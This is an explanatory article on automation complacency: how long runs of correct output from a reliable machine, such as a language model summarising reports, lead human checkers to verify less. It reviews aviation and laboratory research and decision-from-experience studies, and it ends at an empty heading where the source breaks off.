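# Complacency from reliable AI: how long runs of correct output wear down trained checking

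## What complacency is and how it is measured

Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise a machine to check it less than they should, usually after a long period without apparent problems. Most research on it comes from aircraft cockpits and laboratory simulations of them, and later studies looked at drivers and programmers.

Suppose a military staff officer uses a language model to condense long reports for her commander. Her training taught her to check every citation and figure against the original. She checks 200 items a week for ten weeks and finds all 2,000 correct. In the eleventh week, a summary gives a bridge's load limit as 60 tonnes instead of the 40 in the engineers' report, and she passes it on without opening the report.

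It is tempting to call her complacent and leave it there. Whether she was is harder to settle than it looks.

### The terms

Checking, or verification, means comparing a machine's output with independent information before acting on it. Rereading the output or asking the same model whether it is sure does not count.

Reliability is the share of a machine's outputs that are correct on a given kind of task. The kind of task matters because a good record on one kind may not carry over to another. One wrong figure in 2,200 is a reliability of about 99.95 percent, but if the first 2,000 figures came from routine supply returns and the bridge figure came from a scanned engineering survey, the officer learned almost nothing in ten good weeks about the machine's reliability on surveys.

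A person shows calibrated reliance when she relies on a machine as much as its actual reliability on the task justifies. Complacency is a form of over-reliance in which she checks or monitors the machine less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant, so that failures can go unnoticed. The definition includes the stakes because an error rate that is acceptable for a canteen menu could be dangerous when calculating whether a bridge can carry a vehicle.

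Automation bias is a close relative. It means using a machine's advice as a substitute for looking at the available evidence, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on machine advice that is wrong, as when the officer's colleagues send 50-tonne vehicles over the bridge. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning or left something out. Suppose the summary drops the paragraph about the bridge altogether, and so nobody looks for another crossing. (The officer's training does not help her here, even if she follows it to the letter. A missing paragraph has no citation to check.)

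Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both literatures and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They found that complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention, which is the case on most working days on a staff.

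### From a label on incident reports to a research subject

The term "complacency" came into this field through aviation incident reports. On April 15, 1976, NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), where pilots, air traffic controllers and anyone else could confidentially report things that had gone wrong. It received 1,464 reports in its first three months. Analysts coded the reports under set headings, one of which was complacency. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, quotes the ASRS definition: self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory ...".

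Later writers usually cite the system's first quarterly report for this definition, although the word "complacency" does not appear in its text. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) wrote in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* that growing automation had brought human problems whose potential for serious trouble people might not fully understand. One of their examples shows how much the definition depends on the word "unjustified". On May 16, 1976, the radar data processing at Miami's air traffic control center failed for five minutes. The indicator that should have marked the display as frozen also failed, so the screens still looked normal, and a controller who believed the display was live was wrong but hardly complacent.

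In 1981 the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener gave a talk titled "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" at a Flight Safety Foundation seminar. He wanted experiments in place of anecdotes. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, attributes to the talk a passage saying that complacency comes from "the very things that should prevent accidents", such as experience, training and knowledge. The experiment that most later work builds on did not appear until 1993.

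Meanwhile, use of the term "complacency" kept spreading. For its *ASOS Research Brief* (2023), the aviation safety company ARGUS sampled 50 ASRS reports that cited complacency. It was surprised to find that very few involved automation. Nearly all the reports came from crews whose most experienced member had more than 3,000 flying hours. This fits Wiener's puzzle, but it is weak evidence without knowing how many hours the crews in other reports had.

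Parasuraman and Manzey based their working definition of complacency on what earlier definitions had in common. It has three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less often than some standard or optimal rate, and the shortfall has an observable effect on performance, typically a missed failure or a very late response to one.

The officer was supposed to be checking the summaries, and the wrong load limit went out, so two parts of the definition are clearly met. The middle part is harder to judge because it needs a standard for how much she should have checked. If the standard is her course's rule that she check everything, she fell short. If the right rate for a machine this reliable is one item in five, she may have kept to it and been unlucky.

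### Is it only a folk label?

Some researchers think the word "complacency" does more harm than good. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific one. They found three faults in such models. People use them to replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into specific things they can measure. No observation can prove the models false. People also apply them to situations they were never meant for.

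SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, records critics' complaint that using the term creates an illusion of understanding. "She missed the error because she was complacent" sounds like an explanation, but it may only restate that she missed the error. Aerossurance reports that a widely used scheme for classifying accident causes lists complacency among adverse mental states without defining it. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed track-worker accidents and near misses since 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" to be a factor in 75 percent of them. A factor that common does not help much in telling one case from another.

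Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent unfairly blames the operator for a missed signal when the fault may lie in the system's design.

Dekker and Hollnagel proposed putting less emphasis on inferred states of mind and studying what people do. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, suggested in 2012 that investigators talk about how people perceive risk and how much they tolerate. The officer may have come to believe that the model no longer makes mistakes, or she may know that it does and have decided that another hour of checking was not worth it. The distinction is useful because correcting a false belief will not do much for an overworked officer who never held it.

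Defenders of the field's vocabulary answered that the critics had overlooked a large body of experiments. They defended three related concepts (situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation) and argued that researchers can measure each one. This was at best an indirect defence of complacency, which was not among the three. Parasuraman and Manzey's definition does more to meet the objection because it concerns monitoring and its results and doesn't mention self-satisfaction. The critics were not satisfied, and *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015) revived an older charge that Parasuraman and Manzey's model, which links complacency to biased attention and a loss of situation awareness, is circular. According to this charge, researchers infer that an operator lost awareness because she missed a failure, then use the loss of awareness to explain why she missed it.

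The charge is correct for any study or accident report in which the miss is the only evidence of complacency. It is much weaker when checking has been measured separately from the miss. For example, if a log shows that the officer opened every source in week two but only one in ten by week nine, the claim that she was checking less is testable, because the log could have shown that she wasn't.

### What researchers measure

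The most direct way to measure complacency is to make a simulated machine fail at moments the participant cannot predict, then divide the number of failures the participant reports by the number that occurred. This score measures the outcome that ultimately matters, but it does not show why a person missed a failure. She may never have looked, may have looked without taking it in, or may have noticed it and not reported it. A miss also does not prove that she monitored too little, because someone who checks a machine at a sensible rate will still miss some failures that fall between checks.

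Complacency is especially hard to measure when the machine is very reliable. If the experimenter plants one error per person, each person's result shows only whether they caught that error. Planting ten errors in a hundred outputs gives a better estimate, but it makes the machine at most 90 percent reliable. People who notice will trust it less, so the experiment no longer tests how they check a very reliable machine.

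Eye tracking comes closer to measuring monitoring itself. A camera tracks the participant's gaze, and software records how often and for how long they look at the raw data, such as a gauge that the automation is supposed to be controlling. This measures the monitoring rate in Parasuraman and Manzey's definition almost directly. But people can look straight at a wrong value without registering it, and they can notice some changes in their peripheral vision. The measure is even weaker for desk work, because it can show that the officer looked at the engineers' report but not that the officer compared 40 with 60.

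For machines that give advice, experimenters often make participants click to see the evidence. The machine names a fault, such as a leaking valve, and the participant can open various readings before accepting the diagnosis. The experimenter designed the task, so she knows which readings a full check requires. The score is the share of those readings the participant opens, so three out of four is 75 percent. This is the only one of these measures with a built-in standard, and it detects poor checking even when the machine is right. But participants may open a reading without using it, and a full check of every item may be more than the stakes warrant, so a score under 100 percent doesn't by itself show complacency. The method also requires a known list of necessary evidence. That list has one document on it for the bridge, but nobody could write one for a sentence like "the opposing force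 will probably withdraw".

Outside the laboratory, organisations mostly have data on approval rates, the share of machine outputs that people accept unchanged, which software can easily log. Taken alone, these rates are nearly worthless as a measure of checking. If a model is right 98 percent of the time, a reviewer who checks perfectly will approve 98 percent of its outputs, but so will one who reads nothing and rejects two in every hundred at random. On average, the second reviewer will also approve 98 percent of the errors. Telling the two apart requires separate approval rates for correct and incorrect outputs, so somebody has to know which outputs were incorrect. A rise in the approval rate over several months is just as ambiguous, because the model may have improved.

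Questionnaires are meant to measure a person's disposition to complacency. Gawron describes the best known, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed it in the early 1990s from the answers of 139 undergraduates and tested it on 175 more. People rate 20 statements on a five-point scale, including one that cash machines save time compared with bank tellers. In a 2001 NASA study of 40 students, Prinzel and colleagues found that those who scored above the median did worse at monitoring an automated system for failures. They also did worse at a manual tracking task, which is odd if the scale is specific to automation. Scores correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire on everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, so much of what the scale measures may be general absent-mindedness. A score from one sitting also cannot show how a person changes over ten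 weeks.

### Three processes behind a missed error

"Failure to monitor" has several causes. Jones and Endsley (1996), summarised by Gawron, reviewed 143 ASRS incidents from 1986 to 1992 and found it to be the main problem with pilots' awareness of their situation. The most common reason pilots had not been monitoring was distraction by another task. Lapses of vigilance and over-reliance on automation were separate categories. Kaber and Endsley (1997) likewise listed the vigilance decrement, over-trust and the decay of manual skill as distinct harmful effects of taking people out of direct control. These three are easy to confuse because any of them can lead to the same missed error.

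The vigilance decrement is the decline in attention during a single watch. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied it because wartime radar operators were missing submarines toward the end of their shifts. In his 1948 study, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and responded whenever it made a double jump. After about half an hour, they began missing noticeably more of the double jumps. Rest restores performance, and the decline does not depend on how reliable a machine has been, since Mackworth's pointer gave no advice.

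Skill decay is forgetting through disuse. After a year of reading summaries, the officer might no longer remember how to search the engineering archive or read a load table. She could be alert and suspicious of the model but still unable to check it until she practiced those skills again.

A run of correct output is dangerous because people learn from it to check less. This habit builds up with the number of correct results, persists overnight, and can affect someone who is rested and fully competent. If the officer misses the bridge at eight on a Monday morning, fatigue is an unlikely explanation, and if she finds the error within a minute once a colleague tells her to look, she does not lack the skill. These causes of missed errors also reinforce one another, since an officer who checks less gets less practice at checking.

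In a laboratory session of about an hour, people may detect fewer errors because they have learned to check less or because they are tired. These causes are hard to separate because time on task and the number of correct results increase together. Researchers can separate them by giving everyone the same time on task and varying only how steadily the machine performs, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh did in 1993.

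## How steady reliability leads people to miss failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, 24 people did three jobs at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered in a window, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four engine gauges, though a computer did most of that monitoring.

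The pointer on each gauge normally wobbled around the middle of its scale. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, at unpredictable times, one of the pointers shifted away from the middle. Usually the automation caught this, turned on a red warning light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. Pressing the key returned the pointer to the middle. If she didn't press it in time, the program cleared the fault without telling her she had missed it.

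For half the participants, the automation was equally reliable in every block, catching 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5 percent) for some and 9 of the 16 (56.25 percent) for others. For the other half, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The automation caught about 72 percent of malfunctions on average in both groups, so the groups differed mainly in how steady its reliability was.

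People whose automation varied detected 82 percent of its failures. People whose automation was constant detected 33 percent.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, had described the main experiment a year earlier, and its details rule out several mundane explanations for the gap between the groups. Both groups had been about equally good at spotting malfunctions when they practiced without automation. The variable group monitored better without neglecting the joystick or the fuel, and without responding more slowly. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in all eleven blocks that followed. Fatigue alone cannot explain the gap either.

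A less reliable machine can give a better combined result if its supervisor watches it more closely. If a machine catches 87.5 percent of malfunctions and its supervisor catches a third of the rest, together they catch about 92 percent. The variable machine caught only 72 percent on average, but a supervisor who finds 82 percent of what it missed brings the total to about 95 percent. The comparison assumes that the 33 percent figure holds for the more reliable of the two constant machines, which is roughly what the experiment found.

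For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters turned the automation off without changing anything else on the screen. The constant group then caught more of the malfunctions but still did not reach the variable group's level.

### Why constancy might matter

The experimenters had predicted the difference from what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. A person forms a view of a device when she first encounters it, and the view hardens each time the device behaves the same way again. Langer thought that routine, repetition and very high or very low workloads encourage this. If she was right, people should settle on an opinion of a consistent machine early and stop revising it, even if the machine is fairly bad. They should be more willing to revise their opinion of a machine whose performance varies.

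Within the constant group, people whose automation caught 56.25 percent of malfunctions did not watch the gauges significantly better than those whose automation caught 87.5 percent, even though they had to deal with seven failures every ten minutes rather than two. This fits the account above, and it also means that the variable group's advantage did not come simply from seeing more failures.

But the comparison had only about six people on each side, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected, and later experiments did find one.

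Ordinary learning from repetition, rather than a hardened opinion, might explain the 1993 result. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation built from simple connected units that learn from experience. The simulation reproduced the basic complacency effect and the benefit of variable reliability, though nothing in it resembles an opinion about machines. This does not prove that people work the same way, but it does show that the 1993 result is weak evidence for Langer's mechanism in particular.

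Expectations can affect whether people notice a failure, even before they have experienced one. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) used instructions to change how reliable people expected an air traffic control aid to be, then had the aid miss one conflict between aircraft. People were more likely to notice the miss if it came at a time when they had been told to expect lower reliability. So variation in reliability may help partly because people then know when to look.

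### The other tasks

In a second experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh removed the joystick and fuel tasks and left people with only the gauges to watch. People then caught nearly all the failures, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The gauges were no easier to read than before, but people could now watch them without looking away from another task.

This helps explain why an earlier study failed to find the effect. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen always showed 16 aircraft, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half the students had a computer aid that pointed out such pairs. It missed 2 of the 24 pairs, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the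 end.

The 20 students with the aid each faced two conflicts that it missed, and they caught 35 of the 40. Students without the aid caught 36 of the same 40. The researchers had expected the aided students to grow dependent on the computer and do worse, especially late in the session. The aided students were slower to spot the early conflict, taking 28 seconds on average against 14, but by the end of the session the two groups were about equally fast. All nine undetected conflicts came in the last half hour and were split almost evenly between the groups, which suggests tiredness rather than dependence on the aid.

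These students had nothing elsewhere on the screen competing for their attention. They had also been told that backing up the computer was an important part of their job, and Thackray and Touchstone suspected that this had kept them motivated. In the 1993 experiment, the experimenters told participants before the automated sessions to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automated. They added that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants still had to supervise it. Participants may have neglected the gauges partly because they were following the instruction to concentrate on the other tasks. That would not explain the difference between the constant and variable groups, which had the same instructions, but it might explain why detection in the constant group was as low as 33 percent.

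The 1989 result is also weaker evidence against complacency than it seems. With 40 observations on each side, the study could not have ruled out a difference of ten percentage points. Participants spent only an hour or two with an aid that was right 92 percent of the time, and Thackray and Touchstone said their finding might hold only for short periods.

Daydreaming may not explain why people stop watching a reliable machine. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports a test of this with 16 volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, who supervised automation of varying reliability. The researchers expected more mind wandering when the automation was more reliable, but found that the two were independent. Although the sample was tiny, the finding fits the 1993 results, where people who missed failures on the gauges were busy with the other two tasks and did them as well as anybody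 else.

A staff officer's situation is much more like that of the people with three tasks than that of the students at the radar screen. She has a briefing at four o'clock and three people waiting for answers, so if she opens the engineers' report, she has to leave something else undone. Finding one load limit in a scanned survey might also take her several minutes, while looking at a gauge takes a fraction of a second. The competition between tasks that produced misses in the laboratory is therefore probably stronger at her desk. But the report will still be there in an hour, whereas a participant had ten seconds.

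### More reliable machines

May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) tested a wider range of reliability levels than the main experiment had. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, an article on measuring people's disposition to complacency, reports that people detected more of the machine's failures when it was less reliable, but even with an unreliable machine they did worse than people who monitored without one. This suggests that a few more errors would make users more alert, but not enough to bring their monitoring back to the manual level.

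Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson repeated the 1993 experiment in 2004 and added measures of trust. In their study, unlike the original, people missed more failures when the automation was more reliable. However, the people with the more reliable automation did not report more trust in it, as they should have if greater trust were the reason they monitored less.

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. As expected, when reliability rose, stated trust rose and monitoring got worse. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* started from signs in earlier data that people who trust automation more look at it less. Neither pattern establishes that trust makes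 monitoring worse. A reliable machine could lead people to say they trust it and separately teach them that looking is a waste of time. The Bagheri and Jamieson result is a reason to take that possibility seriously, and to measure what people check instead of relying on a trust questionnaire.

Most of the experiments above share a weakness, which is that participants had many chances to learn that the machine made mistakes. In the 1993 study, each participant met between 20 and 70 failures before the automation shut down. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore gave each person only one failure, in either the first or the last ten minutes of a half-hour session. Most people caught it when they had no automation or no other tasks. Only about half caught it when the gauges were automated and they also had other tasks, and they did worse if it came late.

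Fatigue could explain the late misses as well as experience could. Bailey and Scerbo spread the experience over three sessions and again tested whether people would notice a single failure. They found that monitoring declined as experience with the system grew. Since people can rest between sessions, this is better evidence that experience itself matters. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a doctoral dissertation that appears to describe the same research, Bailey (2004) linked the continuing decline to highly reliable systems and to monitoring tasks that took more thought. This is a concern for staff work, because deciding whether a paragraph fairly represents a ten-page assessment takes much more thought than comparing 60 tonnes with 40 once both numbers are in view.

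A more recent experiment came closest to testing automation that almost never fails. Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, had 73 people supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes, failing to mark one target and marking one thing that was not a target. Only 34 percent of people noticed the missed target, while 67 percent noticed the false one. Trust fell among people who had caught a mistake and rose among those who had not, since as far as they could tell the automation had been perfect.

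The gap between 34 and 67 percent matters to anyone who works with summaries. If the summary omits the bridge, the officer is like the people who missed the unmarked target, but she may have 40 pages to search instead of three feeds.

### One machine with several levels of reliability

The studies so far used machines that each did one job, but a language model does many jobs, some more reliably than others. Do people notice which ones it does badly and check those more?

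In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor three automated displays at once, which were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. People spread their gaze fairly evenly over the three, even though the least reliable display warranted the most attention, and they caught failures about equally well on each. They did worse under high workload. The researchers concluded that people trust the system as a whole by default.

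This seems to contradict May and colleagues, who found that reliability made a difference, but the results may differ because of what people had to compare. When each person in an experiment works with one level of reliability, they only have to form an impression of one machine. Here, people had to keep three records apart while doing other work, and apparently they did not. An officer who uses one chat window for both supply returns and engineering surveys faces a harder version of that problem, because no border on the screen separates the two kinds of task.

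An obvious remedy is to give people a second aid that helps them catch the failures of the first. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this in simulated air traffic control. A higher degree of automation takes over more of the work, for example by recommending a decision instead of only organising the information. The paper concluded that having both kinds of aid could help when the more advanced one failed and the simpler one still worked, but could do harm when both failed. A reasonable analogy is a tool that highlights the source passage for each claim in a summary. It would be least useful where the same bad scan caused errors in both the tool and the model.

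### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Students using an unfamiliar simulation have little at stake and no professional habits to protect them from missing failures, so we might reasonably hope that experts do better.

Training doesn't usually protect pilots from complacency. Indramani Singh and colleagues found the complacency effect in pilots in 1998. Scott Galster and Raja Parasuraman (2001) used a more realistic task, testing instrument-rated pilots in a light-aircraft simulator. The pilots noticed fewer engine malfunctions when an automated alerting system monitored the engines than when they did it themselves.

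The best evidence comes from air traffic control. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with an aid that warned them of coming conflicts between aircraft. The simulated traffic followed a proposed system called Free Flight, in which pilots would choose more of their own routes. As long as the aid worked, the controllers performed better with it and found the work less demanding. But the aid failed to point out one conflict, and controllers were less likely to detect that conflict with the aid than without it.

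Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded eye movements and found that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than when they worked manually. The eye movements were measured separately from the miss, so using reduced checking to explain the miss is not circular.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it. It concluded the same about automation bias, which it said can also affect teams. A second officer who reads the same summary may therefore add little protection.

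In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled earlier experiments and found that as machines take over more of the work, people perform better while the machine works and worse when it fails. Most participants in research of this kind are novices in a laboratory. The one serious piece of contrary evidence comes from Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who looked for this trade-off among licensed nuclear power plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator and reported in 2020 that they had not found it. Researchers have argued since about whether to expect laboratory results to carry over to such settings at all.

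Jamieson and Skraaning varied how much the machine did, not how steadily it performed, so their result is not a direct failure to replicate the 1993 experiment. It is still a reason for caution about the size of the effect in professionals. Control-room operators work in crews with set procedures and train regularly for breakdowns, and some of that may protect them. A staff officer reading a summary alone at her desk has less of that protection, so I would be wary of treating the nuclear operators' results as reassurance about her.

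### Minutes, hours and failure rates

The obvious objection to nearly all of this research is that the machines failed far too often. Even the "high" reliability automation in 1993 failed 12 times an hour. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on people who supervise automation, mentions operators whose systems fail once in 10 million hours of use. No laboratory can test a person at that failure rate, because one failure would take more than a thousand years to occur on average.

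A language model on a staff falls between the two in reliability. The officer's rate of one error in about 2,200 items is much lower than any in the 1993 experiment and much higher than the failure rate of the best aircraft systems.

The experiments probably understate the problem for machines like hers. Monitoring got worse as reliability rose in most of the studies that compared levels, and it got worse with experience in Bailey and Scerbo's. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in 1992 that complacency could limit performance at 99 to 100 percent reliability. Participants also knew that they were in an experiment and that the machine would sometimes fail. But predicting worse monitoring at higher reliability extends the trend beyond the range anyone measured, and detection cannot keep falling forever. Thackray and Touchstone thought that definite answers might need long field studies in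 which researchers plant rare errors in real or very realistic work.

The benefit of variable reliability is the finding least likely to hold for more reliable systems. In the laboratory, the automation's bad spells were obvious, with seven failures in ten minutes. Suppose the officer's model alternates between 99.9 and 99.5 percent reliability from week to week. With 200 items a week, she should expect one error in a bad week and one every five weeks in a good spell. Even if she caught every error, she could hardly tell which kind of week she was in, so the model's reliability would seem constant to her.

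## How a run of correct results changes what people expect

What the officer learns from ten weeks of correct summaries affects how she treats the one that arrives in week eleven. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review describes this learning as two feedback loops, one that gradually reduces checking and one that restores it.

Both loops act on what Parasuraman and Manzey call complacency potential, a person's readiness at a given moment to leave a machine unwatched. A reliable and consistent machine raises it, and a heavy workload or a trusting disposition can raise it further. Suppose that on a busy Tuesday the officer gives a summary less attention than it needs. She skims the source or doesn't open it at all, so she knows less about the situation than she thinks. But the summary is correct, and the commander gets a good briefing. This outcome raises the officer's complacency potential a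 little, and on Wednesday she pays even less attention.

The restoring loop starts when the machine fails and she finds out. Her complacency potential drops, and she goes back to opening the sources.

Each correct output can make people check a little less, and they go back to checking more only after a failure they learn about. Many failures go unnoticed, as in the 1993 experiment, where people who missed a faulty gauge never found out and so had no more reason to check than if there had been no failure.

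### Learned carelessness

Parasuraman and Manzey compared the wearing-down loop to learned carelessness, a theory that the German psychologists Dieter Frey and Stefan Schulz-Hardt published in the 1990s. In learned carelessness, people increasingly neglect precautions because earlier neglect had no visible bad result. The theory would apply to a carpenter who stops wearing goggles as much as to someone using a machine. When things repeatedly go well without effort or despite risks, people come to assume that all is well and will stay that way. They then stop looking for signs of danger, which makes them less likely to notice anything that would correct the assumption.

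The officer's first ten weeks do not quite fit this theory. She checked all 2,000 items, so she could learn that the model is nearly always right, but not that skipping a check is harmless, because she had not skipped any.

Researchers have tested some links in Parasuraman and Manzey's account and assumed others. The monitoring experiments support the claim that steady reliability and growing experience lead to poorer monitoring, and Metzger and Parasuraman's eye tracking linked missed failures to less looking. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues reported in 2012 that failures affected people's later behaviour more strongly than correct results did, which bears on the restoring loop. None of these findings shows that unpunished neglect causes the decline, because correct results and unpunished neglect increase together in an ordinary experiment.

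After a run of correct results, people may check less because they have learned that they can skip checks without consequence, or because they have concluded that the model is nearly always right. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving two groups the same correct summaries and requiring only one group to open every source. The experimenter would then lift the requirement. If the people who had always checked now skipped as much as the others, correct results alone would be enough to explain the decline in checking. A rule that enforces full checking would prevent the learned carelessness, but not the belief that the model is nearly always right.

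### Stated odds and lived outcomes

The officer's course might have told her that the model gets about one item in 2,000 wrong, but she saw no errors in her own ten weeks. Psychologists have used small gambles to compare how people treat a rare event after reading about it and after learning about it from experience.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two buttons without odds and could press each as often as they liked, seeing one possible outcome each time, before choosing which button to play for real money.

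In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of those who had read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who had learned by pressing buttons. The button pressers were also less drawn to rare gains. Offered a 2.5 percent chance of 32 points or a 25 percent chance of 3 points, 12 percent of them chose the chance of 32 points, compared with 64 percent of the readers. Over six such problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if experience makes people give rare events too little weight.

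This difference between choices based on stated odds and choices based on experienced outcomes is called the description–experience gap. Hertwig and colleagues found two likely causes. First, the students took few samples, typically about 15 presses over both buttons, and 78 percent of them saw the rare event less often than its odds implied. Second, they relied more on recent samples, which seldom include a rare event. The later half of a student's samples predicted 75 percent of final choices, while the earlier half predicted only 59 percent.

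One objection to the whole finding is that a small sample may not include the rare event. A student who never saw the loss of 32 points did not underweight it, since she didn't know it existed. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, trace this objection to Fox and Hadar, who suggested in 2006 that sampling error explained the gap. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error is not the full explanation.

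Sampling error alone could mislead many officers. If 100 of them each checked 2,000 items from a model that makes one error per 2,000 items on average, about 37 would find no error. But unlike the student who never saw the loss, our officer learned in her course that errors happen. Her situation resembles experiments in which people were told the odds and also saw outcomes for themselves.

### When people have both

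Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer (2008), in *Feedback Produces Divergence From Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice*, had people choose repeatedly between options whose full odds they could see. One problem offered 3 points for certain or an 80 percent chance of 4, and another offered 3 points for certain or a 5 percent chance of 64. The group that saw the outcome after each choice gave small probabilities less weight than the group that didn't. But the researchers' modelling suggested that feedback had moved people closer to the true odds. People tend to exaggerate small probabilities when they only read about them, so experience may have corrected an error here instead of causing one.

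Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011), in *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description*, used the same two problems and reached the stronger conclusion that people neglect descriptions once they have feedback. One group had a description of the odds, another had 100 choices with feedback, and a third had both. The people with both chose almost exactly like those who had only feedback. Making the descriptions more complicated made no difference, and two computer models that learned from outcomes alone could reproduce the choices.

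In *The description-experience gap and its relation to instructional control*, Viúdez, Keating and Arantes (2017) repeated the experiment with 104 students in Portugal, and the two feedback groups again matched. They also tried to give the description more influence by making it clearer. Some students read, for example, that they would get 4 points in about 8 of every 10 tries and that this came to 32 points on average. On that problem, the clearer wording did not bring the choices of students with feedback any closer to those of students who only read the odds. On the other problem, the groups were too similar for the test to show anything.

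These experiments do not show that classroom warnings are useless. An event with a 5 percent chance comes up about five times in 100 choices, so the students would soon have learned from experience anything the description could tell them, and they lost little by ignoring it. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2018) note that earlier studies found no effect from adding a description when it gave people the same information as their experience. A warning about one error in 2,000 is different because it tells people about an error they have not seen in ten weeks of correct results.

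### A warning before or after safe experience

*The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) reports an experiment with a warning of this kind. Participants chose between two buttons 100 times, without knowing how many choices there would be. One button always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents, except that each press had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Half the participants got a warning with these odds before they started. The rest got it after 50 presses and were told it had been true all along.

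Choosing the 13-cent button is a fair model of passing on a summary unread, because each is slightly better than the alternative nearly every time and, very occasionally, much worse.

From press 51 on, everyone had received the same warning. Its timing should not matter to someone who weighs evidence perfectly, because a warning followed by 50 safe presses supports the same conclusion as 50 safe presses followed by a warning. In the first experiment, people with the late warning still chose the risky button 19 percentage points more often, although a difference that size could have been due to chance. They had also seen more 13-cent payments, because no early warning had discouraged them from pressing the risky button. A second experiment removed this difference by showing everyone what both buttons would have paid. In the second half, people with the late warning chose the risky button 80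 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those with the early warning.

In a third experiment, any loss stayed hidden until the end of the session. This is closer to staff work, where a wrong load limit may cause damage long after the summary has gone out. The result was similar, with 71 percent of choices being risky after a late warning and 46 percent after an early one.

Some of this was habit, since people tended to repeat what they had been doing and the late group had made the risky choice for 50 presses. Barron and colleagues estimated that this initial habit accounted for only 10 to 30 percent of the overall difference. Most of the rest came from people giving less weight to a warning that arrived late, and this preference then grew as they repeated their own choices.

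This seems to favor classroom training, which normally comes before use, but the fourth experiment suggests a limit. In that experiment, participants only watched what the two buttons paid during the first half and began choosing in the second. An early warning then had no significant advantage over a late one, and people who had received the early warning chose the risky button 77 percent of the time. An early warning seems to help only when people go on to make decisions rather than just watch. A course that warns the officer about errors and then has her watch an instructor produce 50 good summaries would repeat the conditions under which the warning failed.

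Good experience seems to weaken even an early warning that works. When Barron and colleagues gave another group a full written description of both buttons and no experience, only about a quarter chose the risky one. Around half chose it among people who had the early warning and made their own choices from the start. The sessions lasted 10 to 30 minutes, so the experiments cannot show how much of an early warning's effect remains after ten weeks.

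Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In 1995, American regulators required a prominent warning on cisapride, a stomach drug. Barron and colleagues cite a study in which use then fell by 17 percent among first-time users but rose by 2 percent among repeat users. The comparison is weak, as they acknowledge, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. (A patient who has taken a drug for a year without trouble also has some reason to think it suits her.) Research on product labels points the same way. In the doctoral dissertation *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, Conzola counts a "familiarity effect" among the most consistent findings in that field. People familiar with a product are less likely to notice, read, remember or follow its warnings.

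### Is it learning at all?

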